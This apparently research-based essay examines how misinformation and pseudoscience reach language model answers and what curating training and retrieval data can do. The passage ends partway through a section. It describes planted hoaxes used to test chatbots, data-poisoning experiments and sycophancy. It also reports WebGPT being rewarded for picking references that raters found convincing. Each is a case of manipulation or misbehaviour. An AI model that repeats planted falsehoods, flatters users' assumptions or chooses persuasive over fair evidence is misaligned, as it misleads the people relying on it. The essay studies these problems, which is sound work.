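# Misinformation and pseudoscience in language model answers: what curating the information they learn from and retrieve can achieve

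## How false text can reach a language model's answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Both sources contain misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, whether or not they were intended to deceive. One proposed remedy is upstream curation, in which developers would remove, label, add or select text before a model learns from it or looks it up. This is meant to make answers more accurate and less likely to inflame conflicts. How much it can achieve depends on how a false statement gets from a web page into an answer.

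In at least one case, the person who planted a false statement followed its spread. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens, to show students where chatbots get their information. She put the word into some blog posts and into preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* dates the hoax to 2024. The preprints contained plenty of warnings, including a main author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", a statement in the methods section that the study was fiction, and thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

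Osmanovic Thunström then described symptoms to chatbots. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the systems that repeated the claim. Later a peer-reviewed journal article cited the hoax and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she thinks made the chatbots still more likely to treat the condition as real.

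Her account doesn't make clear whether the text reached the chatbots through training or live search. She mentions both Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that many developers train on, and the chatbots' live connection to the internet. She also recalls that they picked up her posts "immediately", which suggests live search, because a new model takes months to train.

### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

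Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next piece of text in a corpus (the collection of documents its developers have chosen) and adjusts its internal numbers to predict better. This procedure rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true, so if most pages on a subject make the same mistake, the best prediction is that mistake.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters or other models prefer.

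In retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model with the user's question. This doesn't change the model itself, so a false page can disappear from answers as soon as the search engine drops it. Removing a false page from the training corpus doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

### Four sources of a false answer

A false answer can come from training text, from a retrieved page, from the user, or from no text at all.

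Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether false text can reach a model's answers through training alone. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to police figures, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of Qwen3.5, an open model, on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text of the same length. They then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of the answers from copies trained on the false posts, 15 of 36 asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. No prompt supplied the claim, and ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson. The numbers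 are small, and the results for the false posts varied across the three training runs (5, 2 and 8 out of 12), but neither control exceeded 1 out of 12 in any run.

False text can reach an answer much faster through retrieval. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist Thomas Germain recounts posting an article on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at competitive hot dog eating, based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours the claim was appearing in answers from Google and ChatGPT. The subject was a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so his page had no competition. Even an explicit preference for reliable sources does not keep all false claims out of answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave the language model GPT-3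 a text browser and told the people who trained it to favour reliable sources. It made fewer false statements than GPT-3 alone, but one of its answers still included the claim that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

Users can also introduce falsehoods. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want, as a known side effect of post-training on human ratings. Recent models remain easy to mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a test that puts misleading material into the prompt and scores how far a model sticks to reality. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%, and every other leading model in the test scored between 14% and 45%. However, much of the effect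 came from misleading worked examples, and a prompt full of those differs somewhat from a user with a mistaken belief.

Finally, models make things up. GPT-3 once gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models still invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named.

Curation can directly address the first two sources. A developer can drop the arson posts from the corpus or keep Germain's website out of the search results. Curation can't filter what a user types or remove a package name that never appeared on any page. Better text might still help a little with these problems if it leaves a model with fewer gaps to fill or lets it recognise more false premises, but the argument for that is indirect.

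### From corpus to conflict

In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2026), Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, several of whom have worked on misinformation policy at technology companies, recommend ways to curate what models learn from and retrieve. They suggest that developers give less weight to medical pages that rely on low-impact journals and more to authoritative sources on sensitive topics, check claims about sub-Saharan Africa against local fact-checkers, and answer questions about current events from a set of trusted news outlets. They treat training data and web search as separate points of entry, so removing misinformation from one does not keep it out of the other. They offer no measurements of how much any of these steps improves the answers.

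The larger hope, that curation will also calm conflicts, rests on a chain:

less false text in → fewer false answers out → fewer false beliefs → less conflict

Each arrow is a separate empirical claim. To test the first, researchers have to change what a model learns from or retrieves and count its false answers. Testing the second requires experiments on people who read those answers. Testing the third requires measuring hostility or violence in a population where chatbots are one of many influences.

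Evidence that false text has an effect at one step does not show that it will have an effect at the next, as a second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu suggests. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using a thousand for each country they targeted. When the researchers tested the fact directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of cases on average. The same models then answered yes-or-no questions (is the capital of France one of these four cities?), and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one city out of eight. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for matched controls, which were models trained in the same way on the true capitals. Some facts that passed the direct test also led to wrong picks. If two tests of the same model can differ this much, it would be rash to assume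 a fixed relationship between what chatbots answer and what their users come to believe.

### Misinformation, pseudoscience and conflict-inducing falsehood

The bushfire posts are typical misinformation because they misinterpreted a real number. Disinformation is misinformation that is spread deliberately. The same claim can move between the two categories. For example, the bixonimania preprints were deliberate fabrications, but the journal article that cited them apparently repeated the claim in good faith.

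Pseudoscience is a set of claims presented as science that lack or contradict the evidence science requires. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) tested chatbots on a claim by the writer Frank Salter. Salter starts from kin selection, the accepted idea that evolution can favour helping relatives, and concludes that ethnic groups have "genetic interests" which migration erodes. Scarso and colleagues argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to variation between them, so an ethnic group is not like a large family. They asked more than 25 model versions to rate the claim's scientific credibility from 0 to 100. In November 2025, most versions gave it between 15 and 45, while the fast versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, gave it 70 to 75. All the versions did well on two control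 statements, one sound and one long refuted.

That study also found that Grok 4.1 Fast's rating of the claim differed depending on how the researchers reached the model, a difference that the four sources do not capture. In February 2026 it rated the claim at 75 through the programming interface and at 5.5 on average through the website, where most runs returned only a zero. Scarso and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect hidden instructions, safety layers and unannounced updates, none of which a cleaner corpus would change.

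A conflict-inducing falsehood is a false claim about a group, event or state that raises hostility or violence between groups when people believe it. Nobody can confirm from a claim's wording alone that it has this effect. Salter's claim plausibly belongs here as well as under pseudoscience, since it presents migrants as a biological threat. Tian and Rizoiu recount an earlier case, in which Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its voice assistant, Alexa, gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites.

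### TruthfulQA and the imitation of human error

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known expression of the worry that web text itself teaches models to be wrong. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. The paper introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the text a model has trained on. These are not a failure of training, because a perfect predictor of human writing would predict human mistakes too. More training should, by contrast, correct GPT-3's errors in multiplication. Larger models imitate their training text better, so they should do worse on these questions.

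The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

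The choice of questions could have produced part of this result. To arrive at 437 of the 817 questions, Lin and colleagues tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. But GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the selection, showed the same trend, and rewording the questions barely changed the scores. When one to three words were changed to turn a question into ordinary trivia, the larger models again scored higher than the smaller ones.

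The finding about size has not lasted. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues added results for newer systems whose scores slowly rose again with size among the largest versions. One was Gopher, a DeepMind model with more heavily filtered pretraining text. Its result does not show that filtering helped, because Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways and was not compared with an unfiltered version of the same model. The role of post-training is better documented. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on TruthfulQA after pretraining, and the large gain came with post-training, though OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained the test's questions. Post-training does not always help. In the models that *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) covers, training on human preferences lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by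 25% on average.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that by January 2025 the most capable models often had the highest scores, and the best score was probably close to the human level. Scores seemed to rise with size even in models without post-training. This is hard to reconcile with the original account, which predicts the most imitation in those models, though the benchmark's creators were unsure whether the pattern would hold for freely written answers. *When Context Misleads*, however, found that within the Qwen3 family, resistance to misleading text in the prompt tended to decline with size.

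High scores are now weaker evidence than they once were. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, and no information about the question. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, according to the paper's web page. Models may well still imitate common errors on less famous misconceptions. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compares people with GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on myths about autism, and the models gave wrong responses 44.8% of the time, against 36.2% for people. The models did better on myths that scientific writing has widely debunked and worse on those about autistic people's social and emotional lives, which is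 consistent with models reproducing whatever the available text contains. GPT-4 dates from 2023, however, so the comparison may understate how well newer models would do against people.

A system could get a perfect score on TruthfulQA without being truth-seeking. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. The GPT-3 setup that was truthful on 58% of questions gave answers that were both true and informative on only 21%. A truth-seeking system weighs evidence, corrects itself and states its uncertainty. A carefully edited almanac is accurate without doing any of this, and curation aims most directly at this kind of accuracy.

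One of the two qualities can even get worse as the other improves. Nakano and colleagues warned that rewarding WebGPT for well-supported answers also rewarded it for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't reflect the evidence fairly. OpenAI compared GPT-4's confidence in its answers to exam questions with how often those answers were right. They matched closely after pretraining, but the post-training that made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA also made its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

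## Deciding what counts as false, and who decides

Before removing or labelling anything, a curator has to decide whose judgement of truth to use. A training corpus can run to trillions of words, far more than people can check, so curators mostly rely on judgements others have already made. They can use ratings of whole websites, fact-checkers' verdicts on single claims, the consensus of scientists, or rules set by a government or company, and each of these misses different falsehoods.

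### Ratings of whole websites

Site ratings take the least work to apply, because a curator looks up a domain and keeps or drops all of its pages together. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the company scores publishers from 0 to 100, covers more than 35,000 news sources and has AI providers among its users.

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites. They then merged the available ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 domains. But raters who rank sites in the same order can still disagree about how low a site can rank before a developer should exclude it. Whoever merges ratings also has to choose the raters. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback says in *Consensus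 Credibility Scores* that it accepts only raters who have explicitly committed to non-partisanship and whose lists other reputable sources use.

Site ratings catch sites that routinely publish falsehoods, but they misjudge false articles on good sites and true articles on bad ones. They also leave most of the web unrated. Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a list of 880 domains whose reliability they have often debated. In *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis matched Wikipedia's citations against that list and found that less than 16% were to domains labelled "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" or "blacklisted". Thomas Germain's page about hot dog eating would almost certainly have had no rating.

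A single score for a whole domain also doesn't suit large platforms such as YouTube, which host many kinds of author. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) classified citations in encyclopedia articles by who had produced the cited work. More than half of the cited YouTube videos came from private users, and most of the rest came from companies or news organisations.

### Fact-checks of single claims

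Fact-checkers judge the claim itself, so they can catch a falsehood wherever it appears. They also agree with each other more than their critics tend to assume. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, and found only one real conflict among the 749 claims that both had checked. They had counted 228 apparent conflicts before they adjusted for minor differences in ratings and examined the disagreements by hand (appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*). Small matters of wording can decide a verdict, and Fetzer (2023), in *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say*, gives an example that depended on how one reads the word "anyone".

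Other comparisons give similar results. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports 95% to 100% agreement on campaign advertisements in 2008 and 2012. The reference article *Fact checking* describes a study by Chloe Lim of 77 statements that both PolitiFact and the Washington Post had checked. Lim calculated about 92% agreement, counting "close" ratings as agreement. The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements, or 64%. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared the same two organisations on false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. They found no disagreement about whether a statement was true, but only moderate agreement about how deceptive it was. A curator who removes only claims rated plainly false can therefore rely on more agreement among fact-checkers than one who also removes claims rated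 "half true" or "misleading".

The larger weakness is coverage. The 749 shared claims were about 6.4% of the 11,639 that Lee and colleagues tried to match, so for most claims a curator has only one organisation's verdict. Fact-checkers have never looked at a far larger number of false statements, and a filter that relies on their verdicts will miss these.

### Scientific consensus and pseudoscience

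For medicine and the natural sciences, a curator can judge claims by what most specialists accept. This standard also works for claims too old or obscure for fact-checkers to cover. On a few questions, researchers have measured the agreement directly. In a 2013 study, John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans are causing global warming, and 97% of those that took one agreed that they are. Nobody has done such a count for most questions, so the curator has to infer the consensus from textbooks, reviews and statements by scientific academies. Scientific consensus also doesn't help with ordinary facts about events, such as how many people the police arrested last week.

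Pseudoscience would be much easier to filter if some general rule could identify it without knowledge of the subject. Philosophers call the problem of finding such a rule the demarcation problem. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a scientific theory must rule out some observations, so that a test could show it to be wrong. In a 1983 essay, Larry Laudan objected that this criterion counts too much as science. The claim that the Earth is flat, for example, is testable and has failed the test. Laudan thought no criterion would work and advised dropping the word "pseudoscience" and asking instead how good the evidence for each claim is. Paul Thagard had already proposed looking at how a field's practitioners behave, for example whether astrologers try to solve their theory's problems or compare it with rival explanations. Under Sven Ove Hansson's later definition, a claim is pseudoscientific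 if it concerns a subject within the reach of science, isn't reliable, and belongs to a doctrine whose leading advocates present it as the best knowledge available.

A curator doesn't have to settle this debate, but should learn from it that telling pseudoscience from genuine science takes knowledge of the subject. Software can detect scientific presentation from the text alone, but both have that. Pseudoscience differs in being unreliable, which a filter for style or vocabulary can't judge. Such a filter couldn't identify, for instance, where Frank Salter's argument about "genetic interests" goes wrong.

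### Cases that strain every standard

Some text is misleading without containing a false number. The bushfire posts used a real figure, since 183 people had faced legal action. Fact-checkers would probably rate such posts in the middle of their scales, where they agree least with one another. A filter that removed every page with the figure would also remove the police statement and the corrections. For posts like these, adding a label or a correction seems better than deletion.

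Other claims were reasonable when people made them. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's work in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A medical textbook from 1970 is wrong about ulcers, but a model without access to the old view can't explain why doctors used to tell patients to drink milk and rest. Keeping the textbook with its date attached preserves that history. Curators also need to date their own verdicts, since fact-checks can go out of date too.

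Live disputes are harder, because the curator may believe they are settled. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the possibility of a laboratory accident was again under serious discussion. The opposite mistake is to present a settled question as open. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta accuses Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, of doing this with vaccines and autism by giving prominence to people whose papers have been retracted. To avoid both mistakes, a curator has to judge the state of the evidence and can't rely on a list of approved websites to do it.

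Journal articles can also be wrong. In 1998 The Lancet published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and the journal retracted it only in 2010. During those twelve years, a filter based on site ratings would have accepted the paper because the journal was excellent, and a classifier trained to recognise scholarly writing would have accepted it too. Checking articles against lists of retractions takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only catches papers that editors have already withdrawn.

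### Rules set by governments

China limits how much "illegal and unhealthy information" a source of data for generative AI may contain. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, developers must assess a random sample. They may not use the source if more than 5% of the content contains such information. After collecting the data, they must check it again and then filter all of it. When assessors examine at least 4,000 items of the filtered data by hand, at least 96% should pass.

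The 5% limit mostly restricts content for reasons other than falsehood. It covers 29 kinds of content in four groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, and infringement of other people's rights. The first group includes promoting ethnic hatred and spreading "false and harmful information", so the limit does apply to some falsehoods that cause conflict. But that group also includes harming the national image, which an accurate news report can do. Content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge is in a fifth group, which the limit doesn't cover, so a website about astrology could pass easily. A site with dangerous medical advice might fail, because endangering someone's health counts as infringing their rights.

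Developers must separately work to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two can conflict, as most of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are there because many people believe them. The standard supports the registration of AI services in China, but its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how far the more stringent measures can be enforced, given the competition among Chinese developers.

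The United States government has used its purchasing power instead. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) quotes these principles and instructs agencies on carrying out the order. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful on factual questions, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

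These instructions include no arbiter of truth, list of sources or minimum test score. Agencies must ask vendors for their usage policy, a summary of how they built and tested the model, materials for users, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training to affect factual accuracy, or which hidden instructions the model receives. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In practice, the vendor explains its own standard and an official decides whether the explanation is good enough. The Department of Energy (2026) has since applied the guidance to its own contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

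### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI went beyond selecting sources and had its model, Grok, write a new encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Musk launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased, and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Readers can suggest changes but can't make them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes how, by February 2026, Grok was proposing most of the edits as well as approving them.

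Two comparisons with Wikipedia cover the launch version and the version of September 2026:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to sites they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Articles citing at least one site they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
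| Citations to sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 in merged expert ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Citations to news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Citations to academic work | about 27% | about 10% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |

Wikipedia has an advantage in the first three rows because its own editors wrote the list. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organisation behind Wikipedia. The expert ratings come from outside Wikipedia and also favour it, but by a smaller gap. If anything, the launch figures understate how differently Grok chooses sources, because 56% of the articles were adapted from Wikipedia under its free licence. Among the others, 11.7% cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the matching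 Wikipedia articles.

The figures from Mehdizadeh and colleagues come from 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles, which are not typical, and they cover the types of source cited, not their quality. Neither study tested whether the citations support the text, and sometimes they don't. PolitiFact found that the entry on the singer Feist dated her father's death to May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs.

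Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, measured political slant by running the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians through a classifier that estimates whether an author supports conservatives or liberals. The more conservative a politician's voting record in Congress, the more conservative the author seemed, and this effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. They found no extra slant for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. Their classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views, so some of the difference may come from how the two sites describe those views.

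Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four AI models to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. They rated Grokipedia as particularly favourable to economically right-wing politicians and Wikipedia as favourable to socially liberal ones.

xAI's choices also affect people who never visit the site. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report an estimate of roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers by March 2026, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT drew on it for questions about Iran and about a British historian who had been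 an expert witness on the Holocaust. According to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, its content has also appeared in answers from Claude.

DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia had stopped processing edits around 24 April 2026 without announcing it. In August its page on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June. Sina reported in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) that editing had resumed by 1 October. For about five months, other chatbots could cite Grokipedia while nobody was correcting it.

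### The risk of entrenching a curator's errors

Critics of curation worry that a curator's mistakes and politics will reach everyone who uses the model. Readers on the open web can find other pages that contradict a false one, but if a developer filters out a minority view that later turns out to be right, the model may never learn it, and its users can't tell that anything is missing. Such mistakes are also harder to reverse. Facebook could stop removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made as soon as it changed its policy, whereas a developer who had applied the same rule to a training corpus would have had to train the model again. Political pressure increases the risk of biased filtering. A Chinese developer has to avoid text that harms the national image, and an American company that wants federal contracts has a reason to guess what officials will regard as biased.

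High agreement among fact-checkers or site raters shows that they apply similar standards consistently, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. People with similar training who rely on the same experts can all be wrong at once, as doctors were about the cause of ulcers.

The usual reply is that developers who filter nothing have still chosen their sources. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how paywalls, blocks on web crawlers, licensing deals and product changes determine what models learn and look up. One of its examples is Reddit, which supplied an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's searches until early August 2026. Within about a week its share had fallen below 1%, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Google bid $10 million for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, partly to improve its AI models. Both decisions can change the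 information available to a model, though neither was an attempt to decide what is true.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that more filtering is better.

Accidental skew in a corpus does not justify adding deliberate mistakes. If selection is unavoidable, outsiders should be able to see the choices and dispute them. Anyone can read Wikipedia's list of sources and the arguments behind it. Grokipedia's log is much less dependable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March 2026, DiResta and Robertson found that the log listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, even where the articles seemed to include the changes. A developer who filters a corpus could publish the standard, date each version, and keep the removed text so that a later team can restore it. These steps would give other people a chance to find mistakes in the original judgement, though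 they would not make it correct.

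## Finding unreliable text in training data: the case of state-controlled media

After choosing a standard of truth, a curator has to find the text that doesn't meet it. Many training corpora derive from Common Crawl, a web archive. *What's in the Box?* (2021), an early search of the archive for undesirable content, estimates that each monthly release contains 200 to 300 terabytes of uncurated text, so software has to do most of the searching.

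### Ways to search a corpus

The simplest method compares each document's web address with a list of domains, such as NewsGuard's ratings. This identifies the site a page came from, but not who wrote it. Some corpora don't record addresses, and an address can contain the name of an unrelated site, which can cause a false match. When many sites carry the same article, developers usually keep only one copy, and the method misses the article if that copy came from a site that isn't on the list.

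Sequence matching searches for copies of text that the curator already distrusts. Software lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in two documents and calculates the documents' cosine similarity, which is 0 if they share no runs and 1 if their runs are identical. If each document has 100 different runs and they share 20, the score is 20/√(100 × 100) = 0.2. This method finds copied passages even on sites nobody has rated, but it misses paraphrases and doesn't show which document copied the other.

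A classifier learns from labelled examples and then scores new documents. It can catch paraphrases, but it measures only how closely a document resembles the examples. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that developers' quality classifiers typically learn from stand-ins for quality, such as similarity to Wikipedia or educational value. A paper like Andrew Wakefield's could score highly on both.

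All three methods need access to the corpus, and most leading developers keep theirs secret. Outsiders can still run a memorisation test, in which they give a model the first half of a distinctive passage and see whether it produces the second half. A close match suggests that the training data included the passage. A failure is only weak evidence that it didn't, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data (about 1%, by one estimate for a model with six billion parameters). The test also can't show how much similar text the corpus contains or which sites it came from.

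None of these methods can establish that a statement is false. That judgement has to come from the standard the curator has already chosen.

### Chinese state text in an open corpus

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods to investigate whether governments that control the media at home also influence chatbots built abroad. Five of their six studies were on China, where researchers can trace the state's role in the news because the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as articles.

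The reference texts were 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. Waight and colleagues call these texts "state-coordinated media". They avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they oppose.

The first study searched CulturaX, an open corpus that is built from Common Crawl and has nearly 190 million documents in Chinese. Waight and colleagues counted a document as a match if its five-word similarity to a reference article was at least 0.2. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant's figure was 95%.

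About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the leader or institution. Among documents about football or the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that the state-coordinated matches are about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio is a little inflated because it compares copied text on any site with pages from a single site. For a fairer comparison, in a supplement they searched for copied Wikipedia text by the same method and found the state-coordinated matches about 12 times as common, which is still a large ratio given how much developers value Wikipedia.

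### What a blocklist would miss

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a Chinese government domain or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the list of sites is incomplete. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction, as well as Party and state outlets. Together, these ten domains supplied only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches.

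A developer who blocked every listed government and news site would therefore miss almost nine-tenths of the matching documents. The blocklist would also remove 7.64% of all the Chinese documents in the corpus, which implies that only about one in 38 of the documents removed would be a match. Some of the rest would be state-controlled writing of kinds that the two reference sets don't cover, but many would be ordinary news.

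Sequence matching would find more of the text, but deleting every matching document would also remove other material, because most matches share only some passages with a reference article and many are pages that combine several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think most of the overlap comes from standard official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet, and less from sites obliged to print the scripts. A developer could cut out only the shared passages. But for the most heavily affected name, nearly a quarter of the documents contain such passages, and it isn't obvious what a model would then learn about the subject or from which sources.

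### Memorised phrases in commercial models

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what their models train on. For the second study, Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that were typical of the rest. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters in the model's ending would turn it into the real one.

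The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, rates at least as high as those for phrases from other web text. When the researchers allowed at most 20% of the characters to differ, they still found about half as many memorised phrases.

Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess the ending of a phrase without having seen it. Waight and colleagues tested this by counting how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. The opening had only one ending for 44% of the ordinary web phrases, compared with 6% of the state-coordinated phrases, so the ordinary phrases should have been easier to guess.

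They also tried 6,499 randomly chosen three-sentence passages from articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. Models completed 37 of these passages, including one from Xi Jinping's message of condolence to Lebanon's president after the 2020 Beirut explosion. His condolence messages closely resemble one another, so this example is weaker evidence of training on that article than of training on official text in general. Together, the tests make it very likely that American models have trained on Chinese state-coordinated media, but they don't measure whether this affects the models' answers.

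### An experiment with added state media

Of the six studies, only the third changed a model's training data. Waight and colleagues took copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued their pretraining, using the same prediction task on new documents. One copy trained on scripted news articles, and another on unscripted articles from the same kinds of Chinese newspaper, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. A third copy trained on Chinese web pages without detectable state-coordinated text. All the copies then received the same post-training, mostly in English.

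The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model, which had received the post-training but no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. The gap between scripted and unscripted news suggests that the scripts have an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news about similar subjects.

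After training on 64,000 documents, the copies differed clearly in their individual answers. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on web pages said yes. The copy trained on unscripted news said no and described the political system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news also said no and called China a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy".

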